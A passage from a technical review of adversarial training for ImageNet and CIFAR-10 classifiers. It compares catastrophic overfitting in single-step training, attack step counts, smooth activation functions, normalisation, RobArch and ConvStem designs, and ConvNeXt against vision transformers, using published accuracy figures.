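| Fast | 2/255 | 60.9% | 43.4% | 12.1 |
| Free, m = 4 | 2/255 | 64.4% | 43.3% | 52.2 |
| Fast | 4/255 | 55.5% | 30.2% | 12.1 |
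| Free, m = 4 | 4/255 | 60.4% | 31.1% | 52.2 |

Single-step training needed fewer passes than free training because it ran for fewer epochs. Each epoch took two passes per image, where free training needs one, but 15 epochs came to only 30 passes per image, against 92 for free training. Wong and colleagues shortened the schedule with a learning rate that rises and then falls, and with smaller images in the early epochs. They also used 16-bit arithmetic for part of the computation, which on its own would have cut free training from 52.2 to 38.8 hours.

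In Wong and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiments, fast training was the quickest way to reach 45% robust accuracy, but PGD training reached higher accuracy with more time. With the same shortcuts, seven-step PGD reached 50.7% in 69 minutes, while the single-step method reached 46.1% in 12 minutes. These results support a weaker claim than the paper's, which is that fast training is just as effective as PGD training. For small MNIST networks at radius 0.1, where exact verification is possible, fast training did produce real robustness. In that test, 96.8% of images were provably safe after FGSM training and 96.7% after PGD training.

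### Catastrophic overfitting

The two 0.0% results are examples of what Wong and colleagues named catastrophic overfitting, in which a network trained with a single-step attack suddenly loses all robustness to multi-step attacks but still resists the attack used in training. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) points out that the decline is gradual in robust overfitting.

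*SORA* (Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues, 2026) describes how the loss around an image changes during FGSM training. Early on, the loss rises almost in a straight line from the original image to the FGSM example, so FGSM finds nearly the worst change, and accuracy under FGSM is close to accuracy under PGD. A few weight updates before the collapse, the loss between those two points begins to curve, although the network still classifies the points in between correctly. The curve then deepens until the network misclassifies some of those points. PGD finds them because it takes smaller steps, while FGSM steps over them.

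Varying the radius of the test attack reveals the curve. Teymourian and colleagues tested a collapsed network that had been trained at 8/255. Its accuracy under FGSM dropped sharply at 2/255 but remained high at 6/255, even though a larger perturbation should do more harm. At the training radius, FGSM accuracy can even exceed clean accuracy, as it does in label leaking. According to *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025), milder distortion appears before robustness collapses, when the attack begins to lower the loss on a few examples instead of raising it.

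Further training does not reverse catastrophic overfitting once it has occurred. Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, saved a ResNet-18 every 100 batches while training it with FGSM on CIFAR-10. Between two consecutive checkpoints, accuracy under PGD-10 fell from 44% to 11%, while clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%. The FGSM and PGD directions, which had a cosine similarity of 0.82 at the earlier checkpoint, became unrelated.

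Pan also kept a running average of the weights, and its robust accuracy stayed between 44% and 46% throughout the collapse. Moving in a straight line from the average to the collapsed weights changed the training loss by at most 7.5% but removed about 70% to 77% of the robustness. Because the robust and collapsed networks have almost the same training loss, there is hardly any gradient leading back to the robust one.

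### Preventing the collapse

Several remedies make the training attack less predictable. Wong's method does this with a random start and a moderate step size. N-FGSM goes further by adding stronger noise and not clipping to the radius. *Quadratic Upper Bound for Boosting Robustness* (2026) credits N-FGSM with preventing catastrophic overfitting.

Other methods add a penalty to keep the loss close to linear around each image. One penalizes differences between gradients at different points within the radius. Another, which *Time-Efficient Evaluation* lists as a remedy, applies only to the abnormal examples whose loss has fallen and adds little computation.

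SORA, the method of Teymourian and colleagues, adapts the step size to the curvature. It measures how much of the slope survives one attack step, which is possible without extra passes because training already computes a gradient before the step and another after it. Call the surviving share v, averaged over recent batches. The largest step for the next batch is then

$$\alpha^*=\min\left(\alpha_{\max},\ \frac{\alpha_0}{1-v}\right)$$

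where α₀ is a base step size and α_max an upper limit. If half the slope survives, the formula gives 2α₀, the distance at which a loss with constant curvature would stop rising. If the loss is perfectly linear, v is 1 and the method uses the maximum. SORA draws a separate random step between 0 and α* for every pixel value, so the changes also vary in size. Teymourian and colleagues report that it consistently prevented the collapse with one set of hyperparameters across their datasets and architectures.

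A trainer can also monitor robust accuracy and stop training when it drops. Wong and colleagues did this using PGD accuracy on a small batch of training images. With this check, the version whose attack starts from the original image ended with 38.9% robust accuracy instead of 0.0%, but it had reached only 71.1% clean accuracy when training stopped. The check needs a reasonably strong attack. In Pan's collapsed network, accuracy under a three-step attack with small steps rose to 86% while PGD-10 defeated the model.

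Some measures can give an earlier but brief warning. Teymourian and colleagues compared the gradients before and after the attack step and found that their similarity began to fall about 50 batches before FGSM and PGD accuracy visibly separated. Pan saw a related measure decline over 200 to 300 batches. Logging once per epoch would usually miss both declines.

Pan's remedy is to reset the weights to their running average whenever PGD accuracy on validation images drops by more than a set amount. On CIFAR-10, half of the runs without this reset collapsed, and none of the runs with it did. The reset only works with a particular training method that uses three forward passes per step and two extra loss terms. It fails with plain FGSM training, even though that is where Pan measured the drift. Pan attributes the failure to a steady bias that eventually shifts the average too. The observation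 that training loss barely reflects the collapse is therefore better supported than the idea that resetting to the average is always safe.

It is uncertain how much of this carries over to full ImageNet. Pan's experiments stop at Tiny ImageNet, and the batch-by-batch measurements above come from CIFAR-10 at radius 8/255. For ImageNet, Singh and colleagues list single-step models of several architectures, trained by other groups for 100 or 110 epochs at 4/255. The models' robust accuracies under AutoAttack range from 35.5% to 47.6%, so none of them can have collapsed. The smaller radius may help, since Teymourian and colleagues associate the problem with large, fixed changes. But researchers rarely publish collapsed models, so the list is weak evidence of how often single-step training fails on ImageNet.

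### What a second and third step add

Singh and colleagues compared training runs that differed only in the number of APGD steps. All the models below have a ConvStem, a first layer that shrinks the image through overlapping convolutions, and all started from networks already trained on clean images.

| Model | Epochs | Steps | Passes per image | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy (AutoAttack, 4/255) |
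|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-T | 50 | 1 | 100 | 71.0% | 46.4% |
| ConvNeXt-T | 50 | 2 | 150 | 69.1% | 47.5% |
| ConvNeXt-T | 300 | 2 | 900 | 72.7% | 49.5% |
| ConvNeXt-T | 300 | 3 | 1,200 | 72.7% | 50.2% |
| ConvNeXt-B | 250 | 2 | 750 | 75.9% | 56.1% |
| ConvNeXt-B | 250 | 3 | 1,000 | 75.2% | 56.3% |

The second step raised robust accuracy by 1.1 points and lowered clean accuracy by 1.9 points. The third step raised robust accuracy by 0.7 points for ConvNeXt-T without lowering clean accuracy. For ConvNeXt-B it added only 0.14 points, and clean accuracy fell by 0.7 points. Singh and colleagues concluded that two steps are a good compromise between robustness and training time.

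These differences are small. On the 5,000 test images, 1.1 points is 55 images, 0.7 points is 35 and 0.14 points is 7. Singh and colleagues report one result per configuration and don't estimate how much it would vary if they repeated the training, so the 0.14-point gain is best read as no measurable gain.

The rest of the training recipe can affect robustness more than the number of attack steps does. Singh and colleagues list two older ResNet-50s from different groups, each trained for 100 epochs. The one trained with a single step reached 35.5% robust accuracy, and the one trained with three steps reached 33.2%.

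### APGD or PGD

Singh and colleagues also trained a ConvNeXt-T without the ConvStem for 50 epochs, once with two steps of PGD and once with two steps of APGD.

| Test images | Accuracy after PGD training | Accuracy after APGD training |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 72.8% | 71.0% |
| ℓ∞ attack, radius 4/255 | 45.4% | 46.5% |
| ℓ2 attack, radius 2 | 39.1% | 38.1% |
| ℓ1 attack, radius 75 | 16.5% | 14.9% |

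Training with APGD raised robust accuracy by 1.1 points in the norm used for training and lowered clean accuracy by 1.8 points. Robust accuracy also fell a little under the two norms that neither model had trained against. A second APGD step had almost the same effect on the ConvStem version (1.1 points gained and 1.9 lost). This suggests that APGD acts as a somewhat stronger attack for the same number of steps, with the usual trade-off between robustness and clean accuracy.

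APGD is the better default when the main goal is ℓ∞ robustness at 4/255, and it doesn't require choosing a step size. But the evidence for preferring it is limited to one pair of runs, and PGD might have come closer with a different step size.

### A third step or more epochs

By the compute rule, training with three steps takes as much compute as training with two steps for a third more epochs, which would be 400 instead of 300 for ConvNeXt-T and about 333 instead of 250 for ConvNeXt-B. Singh and colleagues did not train either model for that long, but their shorter runs allow a rough estimate.

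Lengthening two-step training added about 2.0 points for ConvNeXt-T (from 50 to 300 epochs) and about 1.8 for ConvNeXt-B (from 50 to 250), or roughly 0.76 points per doubling in both cases. If that rate continued, a third more epochs would add about 0.3 points. A higher estimate assumes that each further epoch adds as much as the average epoch did between the short and long runs. Because returns normally diminish, that estimate is close to an upper limit.

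| Model | Third step (measured) | A third more epochs (estimated) |
|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-T with ConvStem | +0.70 points | +0.3 to +0.8 points |
| ConvNeXt-B with ConvStem | +0.14 points | +0.3 to +0.7 points |

For the small model, a third attack step looks better than more epochs under the cautious estimate and about equal under the generous one. For the large model, more epochs look better under both estimates. Even the cautious estimate could be too high, because robust accuracy could level off or decline in a longer run. The options differ by at most a few dozen test images, so the published data do not settle which is better.

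The same comparison is clearer for a short run. Fifty epochs with two steps take as much compute as 75 epochs with one. Moving from 50 to 75 epochs would add about 0.4 points at the rate above, while the second step added 1.1. This assumes that one-step training improves with length at the same rate as two-step training, which Singh and colleagues did not test, and it ignores the loss of clean accuracy. If robust accuracy is the goal, a second step is probably worth adding before lengthening the schedule, and a third can wait until the schedule is already long.

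## Activation functions, normalisation and depth in convolutional networks

Some changes to the network raise robust accuracy more than a second attack step does, and they add almost no compute. The second step raises it by about a point and increases compute by half. Most of the evidence comes from ResNets, whose blocks alternate convolutions with normalisation layers and activation functions.

### Why the kink in ReLU matters

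An activation function transforms each value that a convolution produces. ResNets use ReLU, which keeps positive values and sets negative ones to zero, so its slope jumps from 0 to 1 at zero. Inputs of −0.001 and +0.001 give almost the same output, but the backward pass blocks the gradient at the first and passes it in full at the second. Adversarial training uses gradients both to alter the images and to update the weights, so poor gradients can impair both steps.

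Xie, Tan and colleagues (2020), in *Smooth Adversarial Training*, measured the two effects separately. (Cihang Xie had also led the earlier feature-denoising project.) They trained ResNet-50s for 100 epochs with one PGD step at radius 4/255 and tested them under PGD-200 at the same radius. The networks kept ReLU in the forward pass, but in the backward pass the researchers replaced its slope with that of a smooth curve called parametric softplus:

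$$f(x)=\frac{1}{\alpha}\log\left(1+e^{\alpha x}\right),\qquad f'(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha x}},\qquad \alpha=10$$

This slope rises gradually from 0 to 1.

| Where training used the smooth slope | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy (PGD-200, 4/255) |
|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 68.8% | 33.0% |
| Attack only | 68.3% | 34.5% |
| Weight updates only | 69.4% | 35.8% |
| Both | 68.9% | 36.9% |

The smooth slope makes the attack stronger, lowering the accuracy of a ResNet-50 with ordinary training under a single-step attack from 16.9% to 12.9%. Extra compute was a poor substitute for the smooth slope. With ReLU throughout, a second attack step added only 0.6 points of robust accuracy, and doubling the training to 200 epochs raised clean accuracy by 2.6 points but lowered robust accuracy by 1.8.

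### Smooth replacements

Xie and colleagues then used smooth functions in both passes. The main candidates were:

$$\text{Softplus}(x)=\log(1+e^{x}),\qquad \text{SiLU}(x)=\frac{x}{1+e^{-x}},\qquad \text{GELU}(x)=x\,\Phi(x)$$

$$\text{ELU}(x)=\begin{cases}x & x\ge 0\\ e^{x}-1 & x<0\end{cases}$$

Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. Every smooth function raised robust accuracy by at least 5.7 points. SiLU did best, with 42.3% robust and 69.7% clean accuracy.

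These functions also differ from ReLU in giving non-zero outputs for negative inputs, which could have explained the gain. However, a smooth function that the researchers designed to be zero for negative inputs still reached 40.3% robust accuracy. They also doubled the negative part of ELU, which makes its slope jump at zero, and robust accuracy fell from 41.1% to 33.2%. A variant with the same doubling, stretched to keep the slope continuous, lost only half a point. Smoothness therefore seems to account for most of the improvement.

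The best result came from EfficientNet, a family of convolutional networks that increases depth, width and image size together. With SiLU, robust accuracy rose from 37.6% for the smallest model, B0, to 58.0% for the largest, L1. A longer schedule, more regularisation and weight averaging brought L1 to 58.6% robust accuracy, again under PGD-200 at 4/255, and 82.2% clean accuracy. Ordinary training of the same network gave 84.1% clean accuracy, so adversarial training lowered it by 1.9 points, compared with 7.1 for ResNet-50.

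On CIFAR-10, Softplus and GELU also beat ReLU, but SiLU and ELU did significantly worse than ReLU, even on the training images. Someone who chose an activation function by testing on CIFAR-10 could have rejected the one that worked best on ImageNet.

### Clean and adversarial images in one batch

Batch normalisation rescales each channel (one feature map) using its mean and variance over the current batch. At test time there may be no batch, so the network uses running averages of these statistics from training. Kurakin and colleagues combined batch normalisation with batches that mixed clean and adversarial images.

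In *Intriguing properties of adversarial training at scale*, Xie and Yuille (2019) found that this mixture could severely reduce robustness. They trained ResNet-152s with 30 PGD steps at the older radius of 16/255 and tested them with targeted attacks at that radius, so their figures are not comparable with those at 4/255.

| Training images | Normalisation | Clean accuracy | PGD-10 | PGD-2000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
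| Clean and adversarial | Shared batch normalisation | 78.0% | 56.2% | 20.9% |
| Adversarial only | Batch normalisation | 62.3% | 52.5% | 39.2% |
| Clean and adversarial | Separate, tested with the adversarial set | 64.4% | 51.8% | 38.3% |
| Clean and adversarial | Group normalisation | 67.5% | 52.1% | 39.0% |

The first network looks the most robust under ten attack steps but is the least robust under 2,000. Training with a weaker, five-step attack reduced its robustness further. Under PGD-2000, the network trained this way on a mixture of clean and adversarial images had 0.0% accuracy, while the one trained on adversarial images alone had 35.9%.

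Xie and Yuille argue that clean and adversarial images behave like data from two different sources. Adversarial images produced larger means and variances inside the network, so statistics computed over both kinds describe neither well. *Removing Batch Normalization Boosts Adversarial Training* (2022) shows a similar mismatch between two ImageNet networks, one trained normally and the other adversarially.

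Separate batch normalisation uses one set of normalisation layers for clean images and another for adversarial images, and shares the convolutions between them. With the clean set, the network classified 79.3% of clean images correctly, and with the adversarial set it was nearly as robust as a network trained only on adversarial images. It could not do both at once, because the user has to choose one set without knowing whether a test image is adversarial.

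Group normalisation avoids that choice because it divides the channels into groups and normalises each image using only its own values. In Xie and Yuille's comparison, it gave five points more clean accuracy than training on adversarial images alone, with almost the same robustness.

The mixture problem matters less for current recipes, because most recent training uses only adversarial images. Xie and Yuille also found that ordinary batch normalisation could cope with mixed batches at a radius of 8/255. Another of their findings applies to adversarial-only training too. Late in training, the variances of individual batches still differed from the running averages used at test time. Xie and Yuille switched to the running averages for the last ten epochs, which raised robust accuracy from 39.2% to 42.2% without extra compute. The switch helped by 1.3 to 3.3 points in all twelve combinations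 of training method and attack length that they tried, but they tested it only at 16/255.

### Very deep networks

With the running averages in use, Xie and Yuille trained deeper ResNets on adversarial images.

| Layers | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy (targeted PGD-2000, 16/255) |
|---|---|---|
| 152 | 62.1% | 42.2% |
| 200 | 63.5% | 43.8% |
| 338 | 65.4% | 44.6% |
| 518 | 66.7% | 46.2% |
| 638 | 67.2% | 46.7% |

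Each doubling of depth added about 2.2 points of robust accuracy. In ordinary training, going from 152 to 338 layers improved clean accuracy by only 0.5 points. Xie and Yuille concluded that a network deep enough for ordinary images can still be too small to fit adversarial ones.

Gaining robustness through depth takes a lot of compute, which grows roughly in proportion to the number of layers. In the *Smooth Adversarial Training* experiments, a ResNet-152 with ReLU reached 39.4% robust accuracy, less than the 42.3% of the much smaller ResNet-50 with SiLU. Combining greater depth with SiLU worked better than either change alone, and a ResNet-152 with SiLU reached 46.0%.

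### Redesigning ResNet-50 at a fixed size

A deeper network usually has more weights, so these experiments do not show whether depth is the best use of a given number of weights. *RobArch* (Peng, Xu and colleagues, 2023) compared components by training more than 150 models on ImageNet, most of them with close to ResNet-50's 26 million weights. It used the 15-epoch fast training method of Wong and colleagues and tested with PGD-10 at 4/255. *Robust Principles* (Peng, Xu and colleagues, 2023) condensed the results into a shorter list of changes and trained each stage of the redesign three times. Both papers are by the same group and report identical AutoAttack results for their ImageNet models, so the second does not independently confirm the first.

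| Change to ResNet-50 | Gain in robust accuracy on its own | Gain when added in this order |
|---|---|---|
| More blocks, fewer channels | +3.3 points | +3.3 points |
| Stem: later downsampling | +2.5 points | +1.0 point (with the wider stem) |
| Stem: 96 channels instead of 64 | +1.5 points | (included above) |
| Squeeze-and-excitation | +2.1 points | +1.5 points |
| SiLU instead of ReLU | +3.5 points | +3.2 points |

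Together, the changes raised robust accuracy from 30.6% to 39.7% and clean accuracy from 56.1% to 62.0%. The standard deviation of robust accuracy across repeated runs was at most 0.31 points, so random variation is unlikely to explain any of these gains. The stem changes added much less once the network was deeper, so gains measured in separate experiments may not add up when the changes are combined.

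**Depth and width.** ResNet-50 has four stages of 3, 4, 6 and 3 blocks. The redesigned network has 5, 8, 13 and 1, with fewer channels in each block. Peng and colleagues describe the balance with a ratio that leaves out the last of the n stages:

$$\text{ratio}=\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{i=1}^{n-1}\frac{W_i}{D_i}$$

The width-to-depth ratio is the average of W_i/D_i over the first three stages, where W_i is the number of channels in the 3×3 convolutions of stage i and D_i is the number of blocks in that stage. ResNet-50 has 64, 128 and 256 channels in these stages and a ratio of 32. The redesigned network has 36, 72 and 140 channels and a ratio of 9. The most robust networks in the search had ratios between 7.5 and 13.5.

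The stem is the part of the network that first shrinks the image. In ResNet-50, it halves the resolution twice in quick succession. Moving the second halving into the first stage preserves more detail for the early layers and gave 33.1% robust accuracy, compared with 31.7% for cutting the image into separate 4×4 patches. When Peng and colleagues let the patches overlap more, accuracy rose steadily to 33.2%.

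A squeeze-and-excitation block averages each channel over the whole image, passes the averages through a small network and uses the result to strengthen or weaken each channel. An earlier group had found that the block reduced robustness on CIFAR-10. Peng and colleagues suspected that the group had made the small network too narrow by using a reduction factor of 16. In their own CIFAR-10 tests, narrower networks with factors of 32 and 64 reduced robust accuracy, but a factor of 16 raised it by half a point, so the network's width doesn't fully explain the disagreement.

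Several other changes made results worse. Replacing batch normalisation with instance normalisation, which normalises every channel of every image separately, reduced robust accuracy to 8.5%. Removing one of the three activation functions in each block lowered robust accuracy by 0.1 to 3.4 points, depending on which one, and removing two lowered it by 2.3 to 8.2 points. Versions of SiLU with learnable parameters had looked promising on CIFAR-10 but were slightly worse than plain SiLU on ImageNet.

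Fast training complicates the comparison because it uses a single-step attack and can lead to catastrophic overfitting, in which robust accuracy collapses. When Peng and colleagues shrank the first convolution from 7×7 to 5×5, clean accuracy rose to 59.6% but robust accuracy fell to 0.1%. A very deep and narrow version also showed signs of collapse, with 61.4% clean accuracy but only 5.7% under PGD-10 at 8/255. Catastrophic overfitting can thus occur on full ImageNet, and a component may rank poorly because it makes single-step training unstable. To check the rankings, Peng and colleagues retrained ResNet-50, one intermediate design and the final design with standard PGD training, and the order stayed the same.

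### RobArch under AutoAttack

The final networks come in three sizes. All the models below were trained from random weights with standard PGD training, and their robust accuracies were measured with AutoAttack at 4/255.

| Model | Weights | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 26 million | 63.9% | 35.0% |
| Intermediate design, still with ReLU | 26 million | 68.9% | 41.4% |
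| RobArch-S | 26 million | 70.2% | 44.1% |
| RobArch-M | 46 million | 71.9% | 46.3% |
| RobArch-L | 104 million | 73.4% | 48.9% |
| Wide ResNet-101-2 | 127 million | 69.3% | 42.0% |

RobArch-S is more robust than a Wide ResNet with almost five times as many weights. Making the network deeper by adding blocks was a better way to scale RobArch-S up to RobArch-M than adding channels or enlarging the convolution filters. Adding channels was the best way to scale RobArch-M up to RobArch-L.

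Unlike the intermediate design, RobArch-S uses SiLU and omits the first batch normalisation layer of each block. Together, these two changes added 2.7 points under AutoAttack. Under fast training, SiLU supplied 2.9 of the 3.3 points gained from the same changes, so it probably supplied most of the gain here too. The combined gain is far less than the 9.3 points in *Smooth Adversarial Training*, perhaps partly because the starting network already had several other improvements.

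For the three RobArch models and ResNet-50, accuracy was two to four points higher under PGD-100 than under AutoAttack. The 42.3% for ResNet-50 with SiLU and the 58.6% for EfficientNet-L1 are therefore probably a few points higher than they would be under AutoAttack.

### What ConvNeXt already contains

ConvNeXt already uses GELU, a smooth activation function, and layer normalisation, which relies only on values from the same image. Mixed batches therefore cannot distort the normalisation statistics, and there are no running averages to reconcile at test time. Instance normalisation has the same advantages but failed badly in ResNet-50, so independence from the batch does not guarantee a good result. SiLU was one point better than GELU in the *RobArch* tests, but those tests used ResNet-50, so they are weak evidence for switching ConvNeXt to SiLU.

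Other parts of ConvNeXt conflict with the ResNet findings. It has one activation function per block instead of three, and its standard stem cuts the image into separate 4×4 patches. Its smallest common version, ConvNeXt-T, has a width-to-depth ratio of about 46, far outside the recommended range. When Peng and colleagues trained ConvNeXt-T with their fast recipe, it reached only 21.4% clean accuracy and 10.5% under PGD-10. They attributed this to the recipe, since ConvNeXt normally needs a different optimiser, a much lower learning rate and heavier augmentation.

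Singh and colleagues' results support that explanation. Under AutoAttack, their standard ConvNeXt-T was more robust after 50 epochs than the similarly sized RobArch-S, and their 300-epoch version with a convolutional stem was more robust than RobArch-L, which has 3.6 times as many weights. The starting weights and schedules differ too much to rank the architectures from these figures, but the results do show that a ConvNeXt can be robust even with a design choice that hurts ResNet-50.

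Someone who starts from ConvNeXt still has to choose the stem and the model size. Squeeze-and-excitation is optional, because the standard ConvNeXt block does not include it and the evidence for it comes from ResNets. The case for replacing the patch stem with overlapping convolutions is stronger, because they helped in ResNet-50 and Singh and colleagues' most robust ConvNeXts use them.

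## Choosing between ConvNeXt, Swin and vision transformers

Swin and ViT also work well with adversarial training and are the main modern alternatives to ConvNeXt. Both use self-attention where ConvNeXt uses convolutions. Early comparisons suggested that self-attention made transformers more robust, but most of them also changed several other things.

### Whether transformers are more robust

Two early studies favored transformers over convolutional networks. Shao and colleagues argued that convolutions themselves weaken adversarial robustness, and Bhojanapalli and colleagues found that transformers trained on very large datasets coped better with corrupted and unusual images. Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021), in *Are Transformers More Robust Than CNNs?*, objected that such comparisons were unfair because they typically used a ResNet-50 with 25 million weights and a ViT-B with 86 million, and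 the models were trained with different data, numbers of epochs and augmentation.

Bai and colleagues compared ResNet-50 with DeiT-S, a ViT-S trained with a recipe that needs no data beyond ImageNet. After 100 epochs of ordinary training, the two had almost the same clean accuracy (76.9% and 76.8%). Under AutoAttack at a radius of 0.001, about a quarter of one step on the 0–255 scale, DeiT-S kept 22.1% accuracy and ResNet-50 kept 17.8%. At the usual radius of 4/255, about 16 times larger, both fell to zero, so a lead at a tiny radius is weak evidence of a lead at the usual one. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models*, likewise attribute a conflict between two other studies, one favouring transformers and one finding no difference, to their use of different radii.

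Bai and colleagues then trained both networks adversarially with one PGD step at 4/255.

| Network | Activation function | Clean accuracy | PGD-100 | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | ReLU | 66.8% | 32.3% | 26.4% |
| ResNet-50 | GELU | 67.4% | 40.3% | 35.5% |
| DeiT-S | GELU | 66.5% | 40.3% | 35.5% |

With GELU in both networks, the difference under AutoAttack was 0.01 points, or five of the 50,000 validation images.

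The two training recipes never fully matched, although the paper presents the result as parity once convolutional networks adopt the transformers' recipe. AdamW, DeiT-S's optimiser, made ResNet-50's adversarial training collapse, and the transformer's heavy augmentation made it unstable. DeiT-S lost 8.4 points under PGD-100 when it used ResNet-50's recipe. Each network in the table had a recipe that suited it, and changing the activation function, which is part of the architecture, closed the gap. The experiment still undermines the claim that self-attention is necessary for robustness, since ResNet-50 has no self-attention and matched the transformer.

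The parity also held only for the norm used in training. On the RobustBench images, Singh and colleagues measured similar ℓ∞ accuracies of 35.5% for ResNet-50 and 36.6% for the transformer. But under ℓ2 attacks at radius 2, ResNet-50 scored 18.2% and the transformer 41.4%, and under ℓ1 attacks at radius 75, ResNet-50 scored 3.9% and the transformer 21.8%.

Another apparent advantage of transformers, their robustness to patch attacks, did come from training. Bai and colleagues used an attack that pastes four textured patches over at most a tenth of the image. Without adversarial training, DeiT-S had 47.7% accuracy under this attack and ResNet-50 had 19.7%. They then retrained ResNet-50 with random distortions and CutMix, which pastes a piece of one training image into another, and its accuracy under the attack rose to 52.4%.

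### ConvStem layer by layer

ViT and ConvNeXt normally begin with a PatchStem, a single layer that cuts the image into non-overlapping patches of 16×16 pixels in ViT and 4×4 in ConvNeXt. A ConvStem reaches the same grid size gradually, using 3×3 convolutions with a stride of 2, each of which halves the height and width.

Singh and colleagues took the ViT version from earlier work on ordinary training, where it had made training more stable. In ViT-S it has four layers:

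| Layer | Grid after the layer | Channels |
|---|---|---|
| Input image | 224×224 | 3 |
| First convolution, stride 2 | 112×112 | 48 |
| Second convolution, stride 2 | 56×56 | 96 |
| Third convolution, stride 2 | 28×28 | 192 |
| Fourth convolution, stride 2 | 14×14 | 384 |

Layer normalisation and GELU follow each convolution. The transformer blocks still receive a 14×14 grid, but each position now depends on an overlapping 31×31-pixel region instead of a separate 16×16 patch.

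ConvNeXt starts from a finer grid, so its ConvStem can use only two stride-2 convolutions, which reduce the image from 224×224 to 112×112 and then 56×56. Each position in the 56×56 grid is computed from 7×7 pixels, overlapping its neighbours by three pixels. For ConvNeXt-B, Singh and colleagues added a third convolution that leaves the grid size unchanged. The ConvStem increases computation by 2.9% for ConvNeXt-T, 3.8% for ConvNeXt-B and 8.1% for ViT-S.

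To isolate the effect of the stem, they trained three small networks from random weights for 50 epochs, with random crops as the only augmentation. One of them, Isotropic ConvNeXt, uses convolutions like ConvNeXt but keeps a 14×14 grid throughout like ViT. All training used ℓ∞ attacks.

| Network | Stem | Clean | ℓ∞, 4/255 | ℓ2, 2 | ℓ1, 75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | Patch | 61.5% | 31.8% | 35.5% | 15.1% |
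| ViT-S | Conv | 62.8% | 34.4% | 39.2% | 20.4% |
| Isotropic ConvNeXt-S | Patch | 60.5% | 31.7% | 20.8% | 4.0% |
| Isotropic ConvNeXt-S | Conv | 62.1% | 33.5% | 40.0% | 23.8% |
| ConvNeXt-T | Patch | 64.0% | 37.1% | 28.9% | 8.8% |
| ConvNeXt-T | Conv | 64.2% | 37.6% | 40.2% | 18.6% |

Against attacks in the norm used for training, the ConvStem raised ViT-S's accuracy by 2.6 points and ConvNeXt-T's by only half a point, which is 25 test images. Against ℓ2 attacks, it raised ConvNeXt-T's accuracy by 11.3 points and almost doubled Isotropic ConvNeXt's, although neither model was trained on ℓ2 attacks.

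The same pattern mostly holds for larger models. With clean initialisation, heavy augmentation and 50 epochs, the ConvStem raised ℓ∞ accuracy by 2.6 points for ViT-B but by 0.1 or less for ConvNeXt-S and ConvNeXt-B. ConvNeXt-S still gained seven points in ℓ2. The benefit is less consistent in ℓ1, where ViT-B lost about two points.

### What the stem experiments leave unexplained

The ℓ2 gain in ConvNeXt-T depends on the rest of the recipe. Singh and colleagues changed the recipe in stages, keeping the earlier changes at each stage.

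| Training of ConvNeXt-T | ℓ2 accuracy, PatchStem | ℓ2 accuracy, ConvStem |
|---|---|---|
| Random weights, crops only, 50 epochs | 28.9% | 40.2% |
| Clean initialisation | 42.4% | 42.4% |
| Heavy augmentation | 38.1% | 47.8% |
| 300 epochs | 38.0% | 48.4% |

Clean initialisation alone raised the PatchStem network to the level of the ConvStem network. Heavy augmentation then made their results diverge again, lowering ℓ2 accuracy with one stem and raising it with the other. The stem's benefit therefore depends on the rest of the training recipe. A standard ConvNeXt-T from Debenedetti's group also suggests this, as it reached 45.3% ℓ2 accuracy under another recipe without Singh and colleagues' ConvStem.

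Tests of individual stem designs don't identify one responsible feature either. In ConvNeXt-T, a single 7×7 convolution with overlapping windows left ℓ2 accuracy at 38.4%, so overlap alone was not enough. Among two-layer stems, shrinking the first filter from 7×7 to 5×5 and then 3×3 raised ℓ2 accuracy from 38.8% to 44.2% and then 47.8%. This suggests that small filters are important, although the 5×5 and 3×3 versions performed almost the same when both started from networks fully trained on clean images. In ViT-S, stems that began with a 7×7 filter and shrank the image quickly had the best ℓ1 accuracy, up to 33.2% compared with 27.0% for the standard ConvStem, but their ℓ∞ accuracy was three to four points lower.

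As a further check, Singh and colleagues tested InternImage, a network built from deformable convolutions, whose sampling points shift with the image content. InternImage comes with a ConvStem, so they made a second version with a PatchStem and trained both for 50 epochs.

| InternImage-T | Clean | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 | ℓ1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With its own ConvStem | 72.9% | 47.0% | 48.5% | 25.9% |
| With a PatchStem | 72.7% | 47.0% | 47.2% | 24.5% |

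Singh and colleagues count this as further support for the ConvStem. The direction agrees with the other results, but the loss of 1.3 points in ℓ2 is far smaller than the gap of almost ten points in ConvNeXt-T under similar training, and could come partly from the PatchStem version's slightly weaker clean starting point. They leave open why the ConvStem helps so much against unseen norms. It is still worth using because it adds little compute and rarely hurts.

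### Attention and the shrinking grid

Comparing Isotropic ConvNeXt with ViT is also a fairly direct test of convolution against attention, because the two differ mainly in that respect. After 300 epochs with a PatchStem, Isotropic ConvNeXt reached 44.2% ℓ∞ accuracy and ViT-S reached 44.0%. The ordinary ConvNeXt-T, whose grid shrinks in stages, reached 48.6% with slightly more computation and about a quarter more weights. With ConvStems, Isotropic ConvNeXt reached 45.9%, ViT-S 48.1% and ConvNeXt-T 49.5%. Shrinking the grid thus helped convolutional networks with either stem, while attention helped only with a ConvStem.

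Transformers also seem to benefit from a shrinking grid. Singh and colleagues list two models from the EasyRobust software toolkit, both trained for 90 epochs with three attack steps. Swin-B, which shrinks its grid, reached 48.1%, compared with 43.0% for ViT-B, which does not.

XCiT is a different compromise between the families. Standard self-attention compares every patch with every other, so computation grows with the square of the number of patches. XCiT computes attention between feature channels instead, so its computation grows linearly with the number of patches. It begins with a stack of convolutions and later uses small convolutions to pass information between neighbouring patches. Like ViT, it keeps one grid size throughout.

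Debenedetti's group trained three small networks for 110 epochs each with one attack step. In ℓ∞ accuracy, ViT-S reached 37.9%, XCiT-S12 41.8% and ConvNeXt-T 44.4%. XCiT's convolutional elements may account for some of its lead over ViT. XCiT-S12 was about one point better than ConvNeXt-T in both ℓ2 and ℓ1. XCiT-L12 has four times as many weights as XCiT-S12 but reached only 47.6% in ℓ∞, so there is little reason to choose XCiT for a new ℓ∞ model.

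### The large ConvNeXt and Swin models

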